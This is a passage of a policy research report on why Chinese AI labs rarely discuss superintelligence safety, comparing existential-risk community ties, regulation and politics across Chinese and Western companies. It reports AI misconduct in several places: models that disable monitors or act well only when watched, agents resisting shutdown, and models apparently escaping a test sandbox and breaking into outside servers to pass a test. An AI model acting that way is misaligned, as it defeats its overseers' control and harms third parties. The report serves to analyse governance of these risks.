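Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and China's only Turing Award winner, is the most eminent of the worried scientists. In October 2023 he and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Russell and Yoshua Bengio (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Five of these meetings had taken place by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in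 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The following year he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence.

Yao is more alarmed than most of his colleagues. At the same Shanghai conference Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility. The three scientists whom Logogram compares agree that advanced AI could be dangerous but differ on what to do about it:

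- **Huang Tiejun** chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed lab. He signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, so safety work should speed up while AI keeps improving. His own academy has produced little safety research. He expects AGI around 2045.
- **Zhou Bowen** runs Shanghai AI Laboratory. He wants safety and capability to rise together, so that a graph of one against the other makes a 45-degree line. METR had published a similar graph shortly before he first presented this, so he may have got the idea from there. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, and its framework sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for severe risks.
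- **Zhang Bo**, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worried first about AI that already existed. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only once they were as clever as humans, but had already lost it while the machines were still crude. He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger.

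Logogram considers whether such statements are just for show. Some Chinese experts may well want to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists, and none is likely to contradict the party in public. But most of the sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners.

### What elite students think

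Students are a better guide than professors to what the labs' next recruits believe. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities. Corvino and Li used message boards open only to current students and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan.

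| Question | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |
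| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |

The last row matters most here, because almost two thirds of the students rejected the central claim of the existential-risk communities. In an American poll with similar wording, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, but so had Americans in a similar survey.

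The 17.3% who worried were about 178 students, more than the whole Chinese-speaking effective altruist chat group had in 2018. When the students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk came second, behind surveillance. So a local community could have found recruits at both universities.

The answers need some caution. Respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and might have hesitated to disagree with the government about regulation. One of the researchers replied on LessWrong that the students he met had been quite relaxed about it and that nobody had asked the pair to get official approval. The survey is also more than two years old and covers only elite students in Beijing. Both researchers also had some connection to the communities. Corvino had worked under the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to his Jamestown Foundation page, and Li's page there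 lists an internship at Concordia AI.

Whether people agree or disagree in a survey also doesn't show how well they know the argument. A student who has read Bostrom and found him unconvincing could give the same answer as one who knows the idea only from *The Terminator*.

### A safety institute without staff

The senior academics' main achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how a handful of them created it.

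The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023 China attended the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and several Chinese speakers were keen for China to have its own. Rival groups then began competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that same June and presented a similar plan at the United Nations in September. The association appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit.

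Its best-known advocates are Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Xue is a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee behind a 2021 document stating that AI must always stay under human control. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a centre at Tsinghua. The founding document calls for early warnings about AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The domestic safety commitments that DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed two months earlier contain nothing as strong.

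The association has much less power than its counterparts. The British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff, but in mid-2025 the Chinese association seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own. It didn't test models, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English, and it used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed it mainly to have a voice in international discussions, though they think the association's leaders are genuinely concerned.

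It is a network of universities, government-backed research centres and research bodies under the industry ministry. That description doesn't include the companies that build most of China's leading models.

### Why the worry stayed outside the companies

One reason, according to Sheehan, is that technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. The Chinese government tends to fill its advisory bodies with academics. A Chinese scientist who wants to act on worries about superintelligence would therefore do well to stay at a university and advise a ministry, whereas in California the same person might have joined or founded a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

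Safety research is concentrated at universities too, and Sheehan found that China's leading AI companies published relatively little of it, unlike American ones.

The professors don't have much influence over national priorities either. Lee describes a small community in China concerned with frontier risks, which appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. *AI Safety in China #24*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that experts raised these risks at the World Internet Conference, an annual event with close ties to China's internet regulator, but that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

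The professors and the companies are closely connected, which is a problem for the missing-community explanation. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua, where Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang all work, and graduates of Yao's elite undergraduate programme have founded leading AI start-ups. If knowing someone who worries about superintelligence were enough to get a lab to talk about it, we would expect more Chinese labs to do so.

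Zhipu might be an exception, a lab where contact did help. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement from the second of Yao's dialogues, in Beijing in March 2024, which listed red lines that AI developers should not cross. That was two months before Zhipu made its Seoul promises, and well before Zhang backed a ban on superintelligence. He speaks up more than the leaders of other Chinese labs, and his lab has the closest ties to the university where the worried professors work. But Zhipu is only one company, and Zhang might have signed for other reasons, such as to gain international standing.

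DeepSeek is the clearest sign that a lab can understand frontier risks and still say nothing about them publicly. Lee cites a report that the company tests its models for these risks internally but doesn't publish the results. If the report is right, some people there understand the dangers well enough to look for them.

### How China came to believe in climate change

Chan sees a precedent in China's response to climate change. China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, so its officials knew the science from the start. For years afterwards they resisted binding limits on emissions. Demand for electricity exceeded supply by 10 to 20% at peak times, and they feared that limits would slow the economy. Some commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy", in which the West was using climate change to hold China back.

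Chan thinks attitudes began to change once climate change was seen as a danger to China itself. In 2006, after a four-year study, twelve government agencies reported that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. President Hu Jintao still said in 2007 that developing countries had to put economic growth first, and clean technology did not become a core part of a five-year plan until 2011. After that, the talk of a conspiracy died away, possibly helped by censorship.

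The response to Amodei in September 2026 looks much like the earlier stage. Chinese state media described his proposal to slow down as a "Cold War playbook". Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. A government can fully understand a foreign warning and still reject it because it sees the warning as a trap.

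If the parallel with climate change holds, it counts against the missing-community explanation. In Chan's account, officials had known about climate change for 18 years before the national assessment, and they were persuaded by that government study of their own country rather than by a citizens' movement or a change in the power companies' views. The equivalent for AI would be an official finding that a Chinese model could escape control in China. The labs would then probably start talking about the risk because the state had.

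Superintelligence differs from climate change in ways that make a repeat less likely. Droughts and floods were visible and measurable in 2006, while nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence. China also imports more oil and gas than any other country, so it had good reason to want solar panels and electric cars whatever it thought of the climate, and it could sell them abroad. Superintelligence safety has no obvious benefits like these. Chan responds that officials don't need to expect superintelligence soon to care about large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and runaway AI systems. But labs that followed those officials might say a lot about cyberattacks and still very little about superintelligence.

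### Readers and insiders

*Superintelligence* helped inspire OpenAI in the United States, while in China, Huang and Gao cited it in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and continued to advise officials and run research institutes. Chinese scientists knew the book's argument by 2021 at the latest, before ChatGPT and before most of the current Chinese labs had released a large model. It is therefore wrong to claim that Chinese labs say little about superintelligence safety because, without existential-risk communities, people there didn't know the argument.

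The lack of communities could still help explain why people inside the labs say little. Reading *AI 2027* on WeChat doesn't give an engineer like-minded colleagues, or friends outside who would complain if the lab went quiet about safety. Chinese professors who worry about superintelligence do know others who share their concern, but they meet at Tsinghua and at international dialogues, and few of them could embarrass an executive at Alibaba.

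The claim risks becoming true by definition, though. If "community" now means people inside a lab who care enough to speak, then labs without one will naturally be silent. For the claim to explain anything, its supporters have to show that a Chinese lab with such people would behave differently. Zhipu is the closest thing to a test. One worried person at the top was enough to get signatures there, but not a published plan.

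## Are companies elsewhere without these ties silent too?

Companies outside China without close ties to the existential-risk communities were mostly silent until governments asked them to publish something. Most have since produced frontier safety frameworks, but only some of these cover loss of control. The middle version of the missing-community explanation therefore predicts the early silence better than it predicts what followed.

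Six companies that don't have to satisfy Chinese censors make a useful test. Meta, Amazon and xAI are American, Mistral is French, and Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine. G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, is the only one from a country that isn't a democracy.

| Company | Ties to the communities | First framework | Loss of control | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | None known | June 2024 | Covered at first, gone by July 2026 | Seoul promises, sales abroad |
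| Meta | Few before mid-2025 | February 2025 | Added April 2026 | Seoul promises; later, new leaders and perhaps SB 53 |
| G42 | Outside help from METR and SaferAI | February 2025 | Possible later addition | Seoul promises |
| Amazon | Feedback from METR; a stake in Anthropic | February 2025 | No category for it | Seoul promises |
| xAI | Elon Musk and an adviser | February 2025 (draft) | Covered from the start | Seoul promises; later, SB 53 and the EU code |
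| Mistral | None known | None by June 2026 | None | None |

### The deadline in Paris

All six signed the Seoul promises in May 2024. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted that only three of the 16 signers had already released detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three also have the strongest ties to the existential-risk communities.

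The others had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. Meta, G42, Amazon and xAI all did so between 3 February 2025 and the summit's opening on 10 February, so the deadline probably influenced them. Meta and Amazon cite the Seoul commitments in their frameworks, and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) described G42's as the culmination of its pledge. G42 also had a commercial reason to look responsible, since it needed American permission to buy advanced chips.

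By late 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with such policies. Existential-risk communities invented the format, but a company could adopt it without having many of their members on staff.

A company could get help from outside instead. On its website, G42 credits METR and SaferAI as collaborators, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback. Both companies' documents are mainly about misuse. G42 set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its website lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition, although G42 had included "autonomous decision-making risks" in its press release among those its thresholds assess.

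Amazon comes closer to discussing superintelligence. One of its three thresholds is AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models, which is roughly recursive self-improvement. Amazon says it worries that this would speed up work on weapons and hacking, but it doesn't consider whether people could still control the resulting AI.

### Naver's borrowed words

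Naver is the hardest case to reconcile with the middle version. It published its *AI Safety Framework* (NAVER, 2024) on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit and almost eight months before Meta published its own. The framework covers two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and defines the second as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver promised to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. That August, NAVER (2024) discussed the same risk in connection with AI becoming "hyper-intelligent".

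Naver names two Korean universities as its research partners, and nobody from effective altruism or LessWrong seems to have been involved. But Naver's phrase about disempowerment is almost the same as one AI Impacts had used in its survey of machine learning researchers, and Google DeepMind had published the same two testing intervals a month before Naver did. Someone at Naver appears to have read the communities' documents and borrowed from them.

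In its announcement, NAVER presented its safety framework as part of a plan to sell "sovereign AI", meaning models built around a country's own language and culture, to foreign governments and companies. So a commercial motive and a few borrowed definitions were enough for NAVER to publish a framework. A Chinese lab could have done the same, especially once a state think tank had pointed it to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

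They weren't enough to keep Naver talking about loss of control. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, no longer has a loss-of-control category. Naver now sorts risks by whether they threaten people's lives and physical safety, their economic interests or their fair treatment. It attributes the change to its shift towards services that combine its own models with other companies', and to South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

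This fits the idea that the communities help keep labs talking about safety. If Anthropic deleted loss of control from its rules, Evan Hubinger would presumably object, whereas Naver may have had nobody who minded. A simpler, commercial explanation is that a company selling shopping assistants, built partly on others' models, has less reason to plan for superintelligence.

### Mistral

Mistral comes closest to what the middle version predicts. It has no known ties to the communities, it operates in a democracy, and it had published no framework by June 2026, more than two years after promising one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies they graded.

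Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warns of different dangers. He writes in a company policy document that Europe risks surveillance, economic decline and the erosion of its democratic freedoms if it keeps depending on foreign technology. A Chinese executive could make much the same argument for building AI at home.

Mistral is secretive about other things too. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it a zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, so its silence about superintelligence may partly reflect a general reluctance to publish. Mistral also trails the leading American labs, so the fast-follower explanation would predict its silence as well.

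### Musk's company

xAI ought to be one of the most outspoken labs, since Musk shares the communities' worry and has funded their work. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI since its early days.

These ties do show in which risks companies choose to address. xAI's draft of 10 February 2025 treated loss of control as one of two main categories of risk (xAI, 2025), 14 months before Meta did. xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six.

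The version of its safety framework that xAI (2025) released on 20 August had little substance on loss of control. To pass the loss-of-control test, a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

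The tone changed in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) calls the idea of a superintelligent system escaping its developers "speculation", though Musk has raised that possibility for more than a decade.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and noted the gap between what Musk says and what his company does. As at Zhipu, having a worried leader was not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had worried leaders too, but they also had safety researchers whose job was to turn that worry into tests and rules, and xAI seems to have very few. If ties matter mainly through staff, counting founders' opinions will overstate how connected a company is.

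### Two sets of rules

Since 2025 the law has given companies another reason to publish. The European Union released its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) applies to developers of the most advanced models. They have to write a safety and security framework and always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, called these four non-negotiable. The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce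 them only a year later.

A company that signs the code may still stay silent in public, because it gives its full framework to the EU's AI Office and has to publish a summary only if that would help reduce the risks. Mistral signed the code, so it may have sent the office an unpublished framework. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

SB 53 does require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, as Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 setting new standards for frontier AI safety disclosures* explains. An analysis for the California State Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as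 a model evading its developer's control.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold than existential risk. A company could comply by planning for a runaway agent that wrecks a few data centres, without mentioning superintelligence.

Several companies changed their texts as these deadlines approached:

- On 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new version stating that it complied with the law.
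- xAI's version of 30 June 2026, a month before European enforcement could begin, adopted the code's four categories and cited the code in its footnotes.
- Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, although it had had a voluntary framework since 2023.

So legal duties affect what companies publish, whether or not they have ties to existential-risk communities, but do less to improve its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the companies it assessed, which mostly described open research questions instead.

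Law and community overlap as causes, because people close to the communities helped write the rules. A company that employs no effective altruists may therefore be answering questions that effective altruists helped draft. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI vice-chaired another. In California, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a year before he signed SB 53.

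### Why did Meta start talking?

For years Meta was the obvious example of a rich American lab outside these communities. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but publicly dismissed their fears. In November 2025, Meta's framework still did not include loss of control as a risk domain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates that version to 14 July 2025.

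In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the much more detailed *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which opens with the aim of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone". The framework defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta assumes that this would eventually lead to catastrophic harm.

It then focuses on two ways this could begin. People might lose the ability to judge whether a model is safe before releasing it, because AI research has become too fast for them to test the results or because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Or they might lose the ability to monitor a model in use, because it disables the monitors or learns to behave well only while being watched. Alignment researchers have worried about most of this for years. By this report's definition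 of lab silence, Meta broke its silence.

SB 53 is one possible reason, since it had been in force for three months and covers models that evade control. Another is Meta's new staff. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead its new superintelligence team. Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks a few months earlier. Meta also took on people from Scale's safety and alignment lab, according to SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed Meta's change in attitude after the reshuffle.

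The law can explain why Meta covered the subject at all, but it didn't require this much detail about models that recognise tests. The new staff are probably the reason for the detail. This is weaker evidence for the middle version than it would otherwise be, because Meta also announced in the meantime that it was trying to build superintelligence, and a company with that goal has its own reasons to think about control.

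Meta's new framework says more about loss of control than its old one, but it is weaker in one respect. The old framework required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the critical level of risk. The new one allows development to continue with safeguards, provided the risk stays within "acceptable levels".

### Two by two

Sorting companies by ties and by country gives four groups.

| | Outside China | In China |
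|---|---|---|
| **Strong ties** | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: all published before the Seoul promises | No company. Nearest case: Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that wrote its framework with Concordia AI |
| **Weak or no ties** | Naver, Meta, G42 and Amazon published after promising to; Mistral did not | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax: no known frameworks |

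xAI falls between the two rows on the left, with strong ties at the top and weak ones below. Meta has arguably been moving up since Wang arrived.

The left-hand column supports the weak version of the explanation. Companies with strong ties published first, without a summit deadline to meet, and the others followed. But the three early publishers were also the three leading labs, which could explain the order equally well. The column can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes no leading lab without ties and only one trailing lab with ties, xAI.

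The bottom row is stronger evidence against the strong version. None of its companies has strong ties, yet most of those outside China published and none of those in China did. Something besides the communities must account for that difference. One possible explanation is the Seoul promises, which all five companies outside China signed and most of those in China did not.

The difference looks smaller when only companies that signed are compared. The UK government's original list has 12 signers besides Zhipu and the three early publishers. Seven of the 12 appear in METR's count of companies with policies, while Mistral, IBM, Inflection, Samsung and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute do not. With five of 12 not publishing, Zhipu's failure to publish is not unusual. If each of the three Chinese signers had the same 5 in 12 chance of not publishing, all three would fail to publish about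 7% of the time (5/12 × 5/12 × 5/12). That hints at a specifically Chinese obstacle, but two of the three signed later and had less time, and a single framework from MiniMax would weaken that evidence.

The companies also copied one another and answered to the same governments, so they aren't independent cases. Naver published a framework without any ties, so ties aren't necessary for publishing one. But we can't tell how much ties matter on average from a dozen or so companies that aren't independent.

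The nearly empty cell is the biggest problem. Testing whether a stronger community would make Chinese labs speak would require comparing Chinese companies that have strong ties with Chinese companies that don't, and no Chinese company has strong ties. Shanghai AI Laboratory suggests that Chinese politics doesn't forbid such documents, but it isn't a company. The idea that ties would have the same effect in Hangzhou as they did in San Francisco is therefore an assumption.

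## Do politics and regulation explain the silence better?

Politics and regulation explain fairly well why Chinese labs publish no plans for keeping superintelligence safe. They explain less well why the labs' leaders seldom mention the danger, because Chinese officials and Party journals now mention it. Politics also helped keep China's existential-risk communities small, so the political explanation overlaps with the one based on the absence of those communities.

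Politics could keep a lab quiet about superintelligence safety in at least three ways. Staff might fear the censors. Managers might feel they already answer to the state, through filings and tests, and owe the public nothing more. Or they might distrust the Americans who raise the subject and not want to sound like them.

### Where a DeepSeek researcher stopped

In mid-September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a post on his personal WeChat blog about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Irene Zhang translates long passages of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model's calculations quickly, and he expected AI to match him at this within six months or a year. He thought society might go to one of two extremes, either communism with much higher living standards or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few tech companies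 hold most of the resources and everyone else makes do with feeble AI.

Liu stopped discussing communism after one sentence because he worried that censors would block the post. He wrote much more freely about the race between AI companies. If he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, he said, other companies' models would end his career anyway. With everyone "this fixated on destroying themselves", he said he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

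So Liu avoided discussing the political system but was willing to discuss the dangers of AI. The post was still online on 18 September, and several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, had covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither backed him nor asked him to take it down. Park (2026), in *Chinese DeepSeek developer: “Anthropic controlling AI is like Hitler getting the atomic bomb first”*, reports that the post had more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then wrote a second post saying he had only been giving a personal opinion.

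This is good evidence against a simple taboo on AI risk, but it has limits. Liu worried about competition and the concentration of power, not about an AI that people can't stop. He also attacked two American companies, which probably made the post easier to tolerate. And the post was on an engineer's blog rather than in a company statement, while DeepSeek reportedly needs official approval before it deals with the media.

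Where he stopped suggests a less obvious problem. A full plan for superintelligence has to specify who would control it and who could overrule them. Altman and Brockman can publish their opinions on that without asking an official, but in China the question concerns the Party's power. A Chinese lab might be free to publish its tests for runaway agents but find the rest of such a plan very hard to write. This is a guess based on one blog post, but it would help explain why the domestic safety commitments leave out superintelligence.

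### Filing instead of publishing

Before a company can legally launch a chatbot in China, it has to file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. According to China Media Project, the regulator's 2025 standards call for the company to filter its training data and label it by set methods. The company then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language the service supports, and updates the bank at least once a month.

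The questions have to cover 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Because the standard doesn't mention frontier risks, a company can pass without testing for loss of control.

Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, also thinks the main purpose of the official review is to check that models obey the censorship rules. But Sacks (2026), in *What the West Has Not Understood about AI Safety in China*, adds that companies take new rules very seriously. When she visited in the summer of 2026, many were worried about a regulation meant to stop companion chatbots from leading users into self-harm or suicide. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores as a precaution.

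No Chinese company has put that much effort into its voluntary promises. The state requires a Chinese lab's safety staff to write a lot, but it doesn't ask for a plan for superintelligence, and few people outside the state are in a position to ask for one. The European code of practice also lets companies report to officials without publishing, and Mistral, which signed it, has published no framework either.

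If this explanation is right, a Chinese rule on loss of control would quickly lead labs to produce documents, at least for the regulator. Some rules are moving in that direction. The Straits Times reports that guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision with the user. They deal with agents that go wrong at work, which is far from superintelligence, but a frontier safety framework could also include procedures for stopping such agents.

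A stronger rule is under discussion. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development of AI that poses an existential risk, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. If that became law, labs would have a strong reason to persuade the government that their own models were safe. But Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China currently needs a comprehensive AI law.

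Regulation is a weaker explanation for the labs' silence. Having to file a chatbot with regulators doesn't prevent a chief executive from discussing the dangers of superintelligence in an interview, and the heads of Chinese labs do discuss recursive self-improvement. Chinese labs also have customers abroad. South Korea's Naver published a safety framework partly to reassure foreign buyers, and the filing rules don't stop Alibaba from doing the same.

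### Warnings from a rival

When Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and *Global Times* called it a "Cold War" tactic. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Many Chinese readers saw his proposal as an attempt by the front-runner to stay ahead.

Zhang recounts a conversation in Seoul that summer with a Chinese visitor to ICML, a large machine learning conference. The visitor had worked around AI for years but was baffled by Amodei's position. Zhang explained that Amodei sincerely prefers democracy, expects AI to multiply national power and therefore wants democracies to stay ahead. The visitor could hardly believe that this was the whole explanation.

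According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing have the same difficulty. They read the same blogs and papers as their American counterparts, but they study balance sheets and polls to explain what Americans do, and they look for a coordinated plot against China. They often miss Americans' sincere convictions and their quarrels with one another.

Engineers have become angrier than the analysts. Liu compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. Most of the comments Zhang saw on Chinese tech forums supported Liu, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of risk as alarmism.

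In that atmosphere, the head of a Chinese lab who repeated Amodei's warnings would seem to be arguing a rival's case. But the atmosphere is fairly new. Zhang writes that until recently Chinese technologists thought they shared both utopian hopes and business sense with the Americans, and their labs were no more talkative about superintelligence safety then. Zhang Peng of Zhipu also signed the call for a ban in October 2025, although an American non-profit had organised it. **Suspicion can help explain why no Chinese lab joined the discussion in the autumn of 2026, but it can't explain the silence of 2023 and 2024.**

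Suspicion also seems directed more at the American remedy than at the danger. *Global Times* reported the Anthropic researchers' extinction warnings only days before it attacked the call to slow down. The report, which Cowhig translated, included their caveat that they did not consider the threat imminent.

Yu (2026) made a similar distinction later that month in *The Ones Most to Be Feared Are Those Who Hold the “Deadly Weapon”*, a commentary in *Beijing Youth Daily*. Yu admits that nobody can be sure AI will do no harm, but argues that people, not technology, cause disasters. In the United States, Yu writes, rich companies influence the government and nobody can really restrain them, whereas people in China trust the state to correct any force that threatens society's basic welfare. Yu thinks this difference explains why people in the West are more anxious about AI than people in the East.

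Lab managers who believed this would see little need to promise restraint themselves. But the commentary is evidence of what a state-run paper wants its readers to think, and managers may disagree.

### The state's own warnings

Superintelligence is probably not a forbidden subject in China, since the state itself keeps raising it. The AI Safety Governance Framework, released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, already included a loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times, the framework says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control.

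The September 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

The 2026 version responds to recent incidents, including AI agents that resisted attempts to switch them off. Sacks describes a companion report from September 2026, also linked to the CAC, which covers risks ranging from attacks on power grids and hospitals to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. It recommends assessing systems before release and monitoring them. She thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European memo.

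Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in the translation quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

The press hasn't avoided the subject either. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, the scientist who had told the UN Security Council about extinction (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence*). In July Zeng told a forum in Beijing that the risk of human extinction from AI had always existed, and the Shanghai news site Guancha used the remark as its headline (Guancha, 2026, *The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed*).

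Two months later the same site published *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm* (2026), a long account of an essay by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. It included his admission that no lab had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning very advanced AI.

### From paperclips to *Qiushi*

The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, discussed loss of control on its website in July, four months before the article that attracted attention abroad. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models were apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test.

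In *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?*, Zhong (2026) explained the danger with Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which covers the planet with them. Zhong also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people completely lose control of AI, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. Zhong concluded that more and more people consider the risk real, blamed lax American rules for the break-in, and urged the world's leading AI companies to develop their models prudently.

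In the November article, *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) went further. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals different from those people expected and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest passage on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

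There are good reasons to doubt that it marks a change of policy. The passage is brief and comes after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity networks, and autonomous weapons. Qing uses all these dangers to argue that no country can manage AI alone, then criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. Qing quotes Xi's July speech at length, but the quoted passages are about shared security and keeping AI controllable, not human survival. jacquesthibs adds that the article doesn't call for slowing down, and that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

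Diplomacy may explain some of the timing. The article appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting contains few details. The official tone had begun to soften in September. About two weeks after the "fearmongering" remark, the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence" (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)).

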